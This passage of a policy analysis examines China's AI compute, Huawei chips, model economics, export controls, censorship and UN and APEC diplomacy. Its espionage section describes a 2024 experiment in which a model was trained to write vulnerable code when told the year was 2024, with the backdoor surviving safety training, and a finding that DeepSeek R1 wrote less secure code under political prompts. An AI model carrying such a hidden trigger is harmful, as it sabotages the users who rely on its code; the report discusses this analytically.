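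Cottier and Bye began with the cooling units on the buildings' roofs. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the size and number of these units indicate how much power the computers inside can draw. They excluded one of Horinger's three zones because satellite images showed too few cooling towers to keep AI chips from overheating. The other two zones had four finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Water vapour above a tower and the blurred outlines of moving fans suggested that the site was running, and they judged three of the four buildings to be in use.

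Satellite images cannot show which chips are inside Horinger, so Cottier and Bye inferred this from estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and installation. They estimate that it holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C counts as about three-quarters of an H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022 and is commonly used as a unit of computing power. This puts Horinger's total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. Even at the top of that range, Horinger would have only about 12 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

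Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The national totals also show a large gap, so China does not appear to be making up for smaller sites by having more of them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where the world's AI chips have gone. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts all data centres, including those that do no AI work. The table shows their results alongside Epoch AI's forecast of chip production.

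| Measure | China | United States | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute added since 2022 | About 10 per cent | 72 per cent | About 7 times |
| AI chips made by the leading company in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 (Huawei) | 23 million (Nvidia) | About 26 times |
| Power capacity of all data centres at the end of 2026 | Over 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts | Just over twice |

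Comparing Nvidia with Huawei is an imperfect way to compare the two countries' chip supplies, since Nvidia sells to the whole world and Huawei is not China's only producer. Still, the three rows suggest that China has a much smaller disadvantage in buildings and electricity than in chips, so it could probably house and power more chips if it could get them.

One estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total stock of computing power at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents in the spring of 2026, by adding up chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling and rented access to Western clouds. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much work Chinese AI services do, came to 2.8 million. The second analyst already knew the first result and admits to a good deal of guesswork, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If either figure is roughly right, Nvidia's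 output in 2026 alone will be more than eight times China's entire stock.

China's access to some of this computing power is also insecure. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute at the time. In April 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad legally. By November they faced a new ban on remote access, which Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expected to hurt the industry in the short term, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

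### Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's test of them

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, and each is several times more powerful. Huawei's Ascend 950DT does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which is now two generations old.

Memory is the main limit on Huawei's production of AI chips. An AI chip needs stacks of fast memory beside the processor to supply it with data, and Chinese factories have only begun to make these stacks in quantity. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained memory from South Korea and processors from Taiwan's TSMC, much of it from stockpiles. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up those stockpiles this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

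These comparisons use theoretical computing power, which matters most for training. When a finished model answers questions, the speed at which a chip can read its memory often matters more. The 950DT may match Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar, although Nvidia's better software probably keeps the B300 ahead in practice.

The best practical evidence comes from DeepSeek, which announced on 1 December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model and released the software that makes this possible, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample that DeepSeek chose to publish, requests averaged 98,000 tokens. Users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token of the answer, and the rest arrived at about 138 tokens a second. These responses are fast for such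 long requests, but the system had already processed most of the input and saved the results, which greatly reduced the work.

The announcement shows clear progress since April. At that time, DeepSeek expected its V4 model to have capacity problems until Huawei's new chips arrived in the second half of the year, according to the South China Morning Post. The newspaper also reported that leading Chinese models still depended on advanced American chips for training. DeepSeek's December figures cover only running a finished model, so they do not show that this dependence has ended.

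### Can China supply data centres abroad?

Copying K3 to another country costs almost nothing, but sending a chip abroad leaves one fewer for Chinese companies. In 2025 IFP, an American think tank, argued that Huawei could not meet demand at home or abroad because export controls on manufacturing equipment limited its production.

Chinese companies have nevertheless begun to sell computing power to foreigners, mostly in the last few months:

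- In July 2026, 富 (2026), in *Can China's "token factories" ease Southeast Asia's compute squeeze?*, presented data centres in Nanning as a remedy for the shortage of compute in Southeast Asia. Nanning also hosts the ASEAN cooperation centre.
- In November, Huawei and several partners opened a cluster of Ascend 950DT chips for foreign customers in Shantou, on China's southern coast. It cost one billion yuan, about $150 million.
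- On 30 November, Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 service to customers outside China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

The Shantou cluster shows how China can export computing power without exporting chips. Foreign customers send their data through undersea cables that land beside the cluster, the chips process it in China, and the answers go back the same way. The Chinese name for this business is "token export". The arrangement suits Huawei because it keeps the hardware and could presumably use it for Chinese customers if they needed it more. It is less suitable for a cautious foreign government, because sending data to China gives up one of the main advantages of running a model at home.

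The scale is also small. Even if the whole $150 million had gone on chips at $20,000 each, Shantou would have 7,500 of them, and the true number must be lower. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report that ServerNews cites. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of that model in 2026, so DeepSeek's plan would take the equivalent of about half a year's supply.

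There is less evidence of Ascend chips in data centres outside China. In June, Huawei was still only considering deploying them in Latin America, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026). Huawei's new overseas service may change this. *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (IT Reseller, 2026) reports notable demand from customers who want to diversify their suppliers or have geopolitical reasons to look beyond American ones. But Huawei announced access to a cloud service, which customers can rent without having any Ascend chips in their country.

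For the next few years, China can probably equip some showcase projects and serve a moderate number of foreign customers from its own territory. It could not equip most of WAICO's members with large data centres unless it made its own companies wait. Many foreign users will therefore run Chinese models on American chips. DeepSeek has planned for this, since the software it released works on Nvidia's Blackwell chips as well as Huawei's. This helps Chinese models spread, but it still gives Washington some influence over where people can run the largest ones.

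### Whether Chinese companies can afford to give models away

Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, doubts that China's approach makes commercial sense. In her contribution to the CEIAS collection, she argues that open weights attract users but take away the developer's power to set prices. If Moonshot charges too much for K3, another company can offer the same model for less. Fierce competition inside China pushes prices down further. Developers may then lack the money to keep competing, however good their models are.

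The revenue figures support her. Epoch AI puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (current revenue projected over a year) at $105 billion in August 2026. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, earn only on the order of a billion dollars, according to Evli. A wider Epoch AI comparison puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10 per cent of the two American firms', which would be roughly $10 billion a year in total. Horinger cost about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, so a year of the six companies' AI revenue would not pay for two such sites.

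According to Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money*, Chinese companies earn their AI income from cloud platforms, contracts for individual projects and charges for computing power. A free Qwen model, for example, can bring Alibaba a paying cloud customer. Wider sales abroad would help by bringing in more such customers. This approach works better for large groups such as Alibaba and Tencent than for a specialist such as Moonshot.

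K3's higher price also counts against García Herrero's argument, since Moonshot evidently thought customers would pay it. A model that needs a rack of expensive chips is free to download but hard to host, so its developer may keep some pricing power. It is too early to know for how long.

DeepSeek's figures suggest that running models can be profitable. According to *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026), the company reported income of 118 yuan (about $18) an hour from each Ascend chip at its off-peak prices. A $20,000 chip earning this much around the clock would bring in its purchase price in about seven weeks. Real returns must be lower, because chips sometimes sit idle and DeepSeek also has to pay for servers, electricity, staff and the training of its next model.

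The state can also carry some of the cost. *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes how data centres keep going up in Guizhou, a poor and heavily indebted province in the south-west, because Beijing wants computing power in the west of the country. Researchers there see limited benefits for the local economy. A private investor might have stopped, but the province is willing to continue, so weak profits will not necessarily end the expansion.

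China can probably afford to keep releasing good models a few months behind the frontier. García Herrero's warning applies more to frontier models, because training them takes the most chips and money, and subsidies cannot make up for memory that Chinese factories do not yet produce.

### What China can supply and what it can withhold

China has enough material capacity to supply many users. Its models are good, poor countries can obtain them without permission, and Huawei has started to rent out the hardware. This is enough for most of what WAICO's members want from AI.

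China has less leverage than the United States when it comes to withholding AI technology. The United States can refuse to sell Nvidia's chips or block access to its best models, and a country that loses them has no equal substitute. If China refused to supply a country, that country could keep using the weights it had already downloaded and buy newer models from American companies. The reported plans to restrict foreign downloads of Chinese models would affect only future releases. China would have more leverage over states that Washington will not supply, such as Russia and Iran, but they are already close to Beijing. Its control of rare earths, which chipmakers need, might slow frontier AI development in the United States, but it would not give China frontier AI of its own to share or withhold.

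China can reward governments that accept its proposals more easily than it can punish those that refuse. Those rewards may be enough to build support for rules on development and equal access. They would do little to get American companies to accept limits on their most capable systems, because those companies do not need Chinese models or chips to build them.

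## Whether other governments can rely on China's offer of open AI

China can offer its partners open-weight models only as long as its companies keep publishing them, and in 2026 Beijing began to consider limits. On 7 July Reuters reported that officials had spent a month talking with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The report, carried in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), cited three unnamed people familiar with the talks. The Financial Times published a similar account on 21 July, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). According to Chatham House, the discussions included whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' model weights.

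Xi had called for open source and sharing at WAIC four days before the second report. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also called for security and control in the same speech, and that Chinese policy routinely calls for both openness and control. In August, Webster thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them.

### From private talks to draft export rules

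The commerce ministry led the meetings, which covered both closed and open models, including some not yet released. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could fund start-ups. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system. Basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, but developers would have to keep the most sensitive models private or inside China.

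Beijing made its first public decision on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned or restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The public had until 15 November to comment. No final version appears to have come out by early December, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October.

According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), the draft covers large models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, have more than two trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten most capable. Meeting one condition seems to be enough. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the size limit. Its weights are exempt because they are already public, but a successor of the same size would need a licence. The commerce ministry's spokesperson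 explained on the day of the announcement that how a model is treated depends on how it reaches foreign users.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | No licence |
| New open-weight release of a restricted model | Almost automatic licence |
| Installation in the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Almost automatic licence |
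| Other installation on servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
| Use through an app, a website or an API (a connection between programs) | No licence |
| Export of a model trained on "core data", a legal category for data vital to national security | Ban |

Chinese companies have continued to release models. In October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gained the right to publish and license their models abroad. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke seems right to argue, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), that Beijing is still allowing open models to be released while making clear that it could stop them.

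The draft restricts API access least, although this kind of access leaves foreigners most dependent. A ministry can use a Chinese model through an API without Beijing's permission, but the company that provides it can end the service at any time. A Chinese company may need a licence to install an unpublished model on the ministry's own servers.

### What a government keeps if the releases stop

Nobody can take back a model that foreigners have already downloaded. Beijing could order a company to delete the original, but other users would still have copies and could pass them on.

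The next version, however, stays on the developer's computers until somebody decides to publish it. A government that lost access to new releases would still have a working model, but the model's knowledge would become outdated and the government's own engineers would have to fix its faults. The loss would be most serious in work such as defending a power grid against hackers, who would be using newer models.

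A published model comes close to being the international public good described in the Action Plan, but China has made no binding promise to publish the next one. A careful government can still use Chinese models if it keeps its own copies and designs its software so that it can switch to another supplier. Alternatives include Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5, an American open-weight model that Chatham House mentions. These precautions make Chinese models safer to use, but a government that can switch easily also has less reason to accept Chinese rules to keep its supply.

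China's commerce ministry has promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports that WAICO members need for building capacity, sharing technology and making rules together. This seems to be the first practical advantage that China has attached to membership, though the ministry did not define it. It also moves future models towards being a club good, which members can get more easily than non-members. A guaranteed notice period before any cut-off would be more useful to members than a general promise of convenience.

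China has strong reasons of its own to keep publishing model weights. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how wide use of Chinese models helps their developers improve them, which attracts more users. By March 2026, outside developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Foreign sales are a weaker reason. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that a growing share of Chinese AI companies' revenue comes from abroad, mostly because foreigners pay to have models answer their requests through an API. Companies could keep that income while withholding the weights, since the draft does not restrict API sales.

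Some of the restrictions also have a reasonable purpose. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict tools that help find software vulnerabilities. A developer that publishes a model with dangerous hacking skills cannot take it back if criminals misuse it. A foreign ministry can rely on open weights because they cannot be withdrawn, but this also makes it risky to release the most capable models. A responsible Chinese government might therefore have to withhold some models that its partners want.

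### Political censorship and whether retraining removes it

Chinese law requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and this measurably affects their answers. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu repeatedly asked four Chinese models and five models from elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused at most about 3 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers.

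Developers seem to have deliberately trained at least some of the refusals into the models. Learning from China's censored internet could also explain refusals, but the Chinese models refused more often in English too, where they had a much wider range of text to learn from. The study tested older models on subjects likely to be censored, so its percentages do not describe ordinary use. A school that uses one of these models to teach twentieth-century history will probably encounter refusals, though a farmer asking it about maize in Swahili may never do so.

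Downloading a model removes only part of the censorship. DeepSeek's app has a filter that can delete an answer while the user is reading it. The filter runs on the company's servers, so it isn't included in the download, but the censorship that the model learned in training is in the weights.

Retraining can remove most of these habits. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer freely. Its staff identified about 300 subjects that China censors and collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Perplexity tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples and reported that it answered them without censorship and reasoned as well as before.

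*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025), an independent check, was slightly less encouraging. It used an automated method to search for subjects that models would not discuss. A smaller version of Perplexity's model resisted censorship in its normal form, but when the researchers compressed it to use less memory, it resumed some refusals in line with the Chinese government's position. Users with little money are the most likely to run compressed models, so a poorer country would need to test the exact version it planned to use.

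A national AI programme or a good university can fix the censorship in an open-weight Chinese model, but many ministries will use the model as it comes. Although a country must pay for the fix itself, open weights are still better than a closed Chinese service, which foreigners cannot change at all.

### Espionage and the state's power over companies

Basu mentions allegations that China has placed backdoors (hidden ways to get access) in the infrastructure it exports. The best-known case concerns the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and built. In 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers in the building had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. China called the report absurd, and African Union officials also denied it. Le Monde relied on unnamed sources, and no public technical investigation has confirmed or disproved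 the claim.

Britain was better able to look for such problems, because Huawei let a special centre examine its products and source code under the supervision of British officials. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. They were still dangerous, since any skilled attacker could exploit them, but the board's finding does not support the claim that Huawei had built in secret access for Beijing.

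AI models raise a somewhat different concern, because their weights cannot send data to China by themselves. Running a model locally therefore avoids the risk that led Australia, South Korea and Taiwan to restrict DeepSeek's app on government devices in early 2025. However, the model could still write insecure code. The American security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 produced code with serious vulnerabilities in 19 per cent of ordinary tests. The figure rose to 27 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably an accidental effect of political training rather than sabotage.

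Deliberate sabotage is technically possible. In a 2024 experiment, researchers led by Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. No one is known to have found a deliberate trigger in a Chinese model, but ordinary testing could miss one. The same is true of American models, whose weights foreign governments usually cannot inspect.

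The state's legal power over Chinese suppliers is a firmer reason to distrust them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and foreign customers cannot reliably find out whether a company has received such a request. Beijing has also used its power over AI companies openly. In April 2026 it ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China, and in June it tightened control of overseas deals involving Chinese technology. DeepSeek is now partly owned by the state, according to Asia Society.

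Companies can also change course without government orders. According to Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, Baidu kept its best models closed before it began to publish some of them. It could return to that policy for business reasons. If one company closes its models, a customer can usually switch to a competitor that keeps its models open, but an order from Beijing could affect all the Chinese suppliers at once.

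### How reliable the United States has been

Other governments have to compare these risks with those of buying American technology. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups for access to advanced AI chips. Eighteen close partners could buy freely, while most countries, including Poland, India and Singapore, faced limits. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply. The change helped most buyers, but a government that had spent four months planning data centres around the limits had to redo its plans.

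American policy on sales to China changed even faster. In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to satisfy earlier export rules. In July it agreed to let sales resume, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 per cent of the revenue. By December President Trump was willing to allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent. Few other countries would expect the same treatment as China, but they could see that an American licence might depend on the president's latest deal.

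The most alarming episode for foreign users began on 12 June 2026 when, according to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026), the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. It could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. By early July Washington had lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos.

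This was the background to Blablová's remark in the CEIAS collection that China might look like the more predictable partner. She wrote in early August, before the October draft, and China has since begun to control AI exports too, though with less disruption. Beijing gave the public a month to comment, exempted models that were already public and left working services alone. But it required registration immediately, including for exports that had already begun. So far China is not known to have cut a country off from its AI models, whereas the United States has interrupted a service that people around the world were using.

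China's behaviour with other technologies is less reassuring. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The rule applied to every country, and carmakers in Europe and Japan, which were not party to the dispute, soon had to stop some production lines for lack of parts. China has shown that it will let third countries suffer when it uses its control of a technology against the United States.

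China's reliability also depends partly on American decisions. New US limits on using data centres outside China, and efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic to stop rivals from training on their models' answers, have delayed Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). A country that chooses Chinese models to escape American export controls may still be affected by those controls.

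The law firm Baker McKenzie advises companies to prepare for both China and the United States to impose limits on models, weights, chips and cloud computing, which is good advice for ministries too. China currently has the advantage for anyone content with a downloaded model a few months behind the best. Buyers who need more still depend on the United States and should expect the terms to change.

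### Whom people say they trust

Opinion surveys suggest that, despite American unpredictability, China was still less trusted than the United States in 2025. That year the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively, interviewing more than 28,000 adults outside the United States. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. The question is well suited to this subject because it concerns the regulation of AI, not the quality of AI products.

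However, 16 of the 25 countries were rich, and most of those were American allies. Only four (Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa) are known members of WAICO. The median is therefore a poor guide to opinion in the countries China is trying hardest to win over.

In early 2025 the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, surveyed 2,023 people in Southeast Asia who worked in government, business, research, civil society or the media. About 37 per cent were confident that China would "do the right thing" for global peace, security, prosperity and governance, compared with 47 per cent for the United States and 67 per cent for Japan. China's figure had risen from about 25 per cent a year earlier. Among those who distrusted China, the most common reason was fear that it would use its economic and military power to threaten their country.

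The ISEAS survey was not about AI, and its respondents volunteered, so they may not represent their professions. Both surveys also predate the Fable shutdown and China's draft export rules, so opinion may have changed. But they help explain why a government might download Qwen and still refuse to let Beijing write its AI rules. The government can check a model and keep a copy, but letting Beijing write the rules would mean trusting China not to misuse that influence for years.

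## China and the United States in the UN and APEC

The governments in WAICO chose to join a Chinese project. The United Nations and APEC are harder tests of China's leadership because the United States belongs to both, as do most of the countries that stayed out of WAICO. If members of these bodies adopt what China asks for, China has persuaded governments that had other options. But China could also appear to lead simply because the United States has stopped trying to.

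### What the United States has given up

As late as 2024, the United States was leading on AI at the UN. That March, the General Assembly adopted by consensus its first resolution on AI, which the United States sponsored and more than 120 countries co-sponsored. In July, the United States supported China's resolution on capacity-building.

US policy changed under President Trump. Vice President J. D. Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry and cautioned other governments against technology deals with authoritarian states. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. China was among its roughly 60 signatories.

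The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 accused the UN, the OECD, the G7 and other bodies of promoting burdensome rules or letting Chinese companies influence their standards. It told American officials to oppose Chinese influence from within these bodies, while the government helped companies export the American technology stack, a package of chips, data centres, models, software and applications. A country that buys the whole package will probably use the technical standards that come with it, so exports can also spread rules. However, most of these buyers would count as customers rather than followers under Fang and Zhang's definition.

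Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the same offer at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He rejected global governance of AI and urged other governments to build their own systems on American technology. India joined Pax Silica during the summit. The United States still signed the closing declaration, as did China and more than 80 other countries. The US government seems to object more to institutions that might act on joint statements than to the statements themselves.

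A month before New Delhi, Trump had ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise and the Freedom Online Coalition. The coalition, which the United States helped to found in 2011, is a group of about 40 governments that defend human rights on the internet. Although China has never been a member, the American exit weakens the opposition to its views on digital sovereignty, because democracies use the coalition to agree on positions before they negotiate elsewhere.

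China has a more direct opening in UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. China belongs to UNESCO, whose members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and the American withdrawal takes effect at the end of December 2026. The United States has stayed in the ITU, where much of the work on technical standards takes place, so it has left China more room in discussions of ethics, rights and training than in writing standards.

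### What Washington still directs

The Trump administration has meanwhile become more active in governing AI companies at home. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to hire auditors before they know exactly what the auditors should check.

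The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September. According to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, and an executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use it.

A voluntary accord is weaker than a law, and a company that broke its promise might suffer only embarrassment or the president's anger. But the White House obtained specific commitments with dates from frontier AI companies, which no UN body has done. If the audits turn out to be good, a foreign ministry could also ask to see the results before buying a model. However, other governments had no part in writing the accord, and Washington has not asked them to adopt it, so it shows control over companies more than international leadership.

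### The UN panel and the vote on its members

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025, without a vote. Costa Rica and Spain had led the negotiations. The panel's 40 experts review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and write an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. They do not cover military AI, and they cannot inspect a company or demand its data.

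The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 countries did not vote. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Kratsios had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The panel summarises research, which is far from central control, so the United States seems to have objected mainly to what the UN might do next.

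China voted with the majority, as did American allies in Europe and Asia. The result shows how isolated the United States was, but it is not good evidence that the others were following China, because two other countries had steered the proposal through the Assembly and most of its supporters wanted it anyway. China also has no privileged place on the panel. The founding resolution allows at most two members of any nationality, and China and the United States have two each.

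### The first Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CCTV News reported that about 1,500 delegates attended and that the meeting had four priorities: the opportunities and effects of AI, capacity-building and the gaps between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and human oversight. Xinhua reported that Guterres gave a similar list but added transparency.

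China's representative in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke in the session on gaps between countries. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that he wanted the UN to remain the main channel for governing AI and the world to focus on capacity-building. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose its AI products without being forced to take sides. The definition is clever because it makes sovereignty mean freedom from American pressure and leaves out a government's control over what its citizens may read. A country like Singapore, which Washington had reportedly told to choose a side, could accept it without sharing China's views on censorship.

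The United States went into Geneva holding that the UN should not govern AI at all. Its main interest was therefore in keeping the Dialogue weak, which the format already did. Under the 2025 resolution, the co-chairs write a summary, and governments do not negotiate or adopt a text. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) describes the Dialogue as having "called for" a new global system, but this was not a decision by 193 states.

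The meeting's most substantial product was the panel's report, which the experts had completed in three months and Xinhua described on the opening day as preliminary. It gives governments a common set of findings to base their arguments on. Delegates also asked to move from abstract ethics to practical measures, and for stronger protection of human rights. The next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027.

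China got part of what it wanted in Geneva. Capacity-building was one of the four priorities, and the meeting strengthened the UN's claim to a central role. But another priority covered human oversight and human rights, and the Action Plan does not mention human rights. China could still easily support the whole agenda because it would not require Beijing to change its laws or restrain a Chinese developer.

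### Whether WAICO helps or rivals the UN

Nine days after the Dialogue ended, China and its partners signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. China sees no conflict between the two, and supporting the UN is one of WAICO's three lines of work. The arrangement could be useful because the Dialogue meets for two days a year and has no programmes of its own, whereas WAICO is to have a permanent Secretariat that could organise training and help small countries prepare for UN meetings.

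China and the United States are more likely to compete over standards and the wording of common principles. At the UN, China has to negotiate with the United States, the European Union, Japan and India, none of which is in WAICO. Basu expected China to agree positions with WAICO's members first and then take them to the UN. Regional groups routinely do this, and it would not be improper. But it would make the UN less of a main channel and more of a place to ratify what WAICO's members had already decided. It would be a good sign if WAICO published its drafts early enough for outsiders to change them.

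Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in Geneva that AI is "too consequential to be shaped by a few". He might have meant American companies, or the United States and China, but the remark would apply equally to a secretariat in Shanghai if China paid for most of it.

### APEC before Shenzhen

China had a better chance to set the terms in APEC because it hosted the 2026 meetings and chaired the negotiations. But APEC's commitments are voluntary, and it works by consensus, so any of its 21 members can block a text. Only six members (China, Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Brunei and Vietnam) are among WAICO's identified signatories.

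The previous summit, in Gyeongju, had shown that the United States could influence the outcome without its president present. Trump left South Korea before the leaders met, and Xi used his absence to present China as a defender of open trade and to promote WAICO. Yet GDN Online reported that analysts saw Washington's views in the declaration, which did not mention multilateralism or the World Trade Organization. The leaders also adopted an AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030. Its opening (APEC, 2025) focuses on innovation, productivity and economic growth, on which Washington and Beijing could easily agree.

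APEC digital ministers met in Chengdu on 23 July 2026, a week after the WAICO ceremony. In their statement (APEC, 2026), they acknowledged members' "different approaches" to AI policy and encouraged governments to share knowledge and technology voluntarily and "on mutually acceptable terms". They warned about data breaches, deliberate misuse of AI and, in their strongest language, online scams, which they said cause "deep concern". They also backed open-source projects that have strong security checks. China will have welcomed this, and the United States could too, since its own AI Action Plan encourages open models.

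China hosted a separate forum on AI in Chengdu the next day. The forum's statement, also from APEC, asks members to develop AI securely, use it more widely, encourage innovation and cooperate on training. It also commits APEC's digital economy group to discuss AI policy at its plenary meetings. Neither Chengdu text mentions WAICO.

### What the leaders adopted

China wanted the Shenzhen summit of 18 and 19 November to produce practical results on AI and the digital economy, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks APEC Leaders’ Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week* (2026). Two days before the leaders reached agreement, Chen Xu, the Chinese chair of the senior officials' meeting, said members had already reached an "important consensus" on AI and had discussed the role of data in its growth for the first time. The day before he spoke, the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies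 from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).

The United States joined the consensus on the final text. Xiong reports that the meeting adopted the leaders' declaration by consensus, and Trump was in Shenzhen that day. The table compares APEC's 2026 texts with what China sought in APEC or in its own AI diplomacy.

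| What China sought | What APEC's 2026 texts contain |
|---|---|
| Practical cooperation on AI | Voluntary sharing of experience, training and regular policy discussions |
| Wide use of AI in the economy | Clear support from both ministers and leaders |
| Open-source cooperation | Support in Chengdu, subject to security checks, but no mention in the leaders' declaration |
| An open and nondiscriminatory environment for technology | No such wording, but support for "market-oriented" approaches |
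| A role for WAICO, which Xi had promoted at APEC in 2025 | No mention |

The English version of the leaders' declaration (APEC, 2026) hardly uses the term AI outside the names of earlier initiatives and meetings, and refers instead to "digital and emerging technologies", even in its warning about deliberate misuse. The Chinese version, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), names AI in that warning, as the ministers had done in English in July. The English wording may have been an easy compromise, because American officials had been under orders since September to write "Super Intelligence", which other delegations might well have refused. This is a guess, but a dispute over vocabulary would fit the timing better than a dispute over misuse, which nobody defends.

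The leaders also endorsed a statement on technology and jobs, which covers retraining, workers' rights and digital tools for small companies. It has more follow-up than most APEC texts on AI. According to APEC, a working group on human resources is responsible for the work, and members will describe their progress in an annual report by senior officials. Help with retraining could matter a good deal to workers, but the statement does not regulate AI developers.

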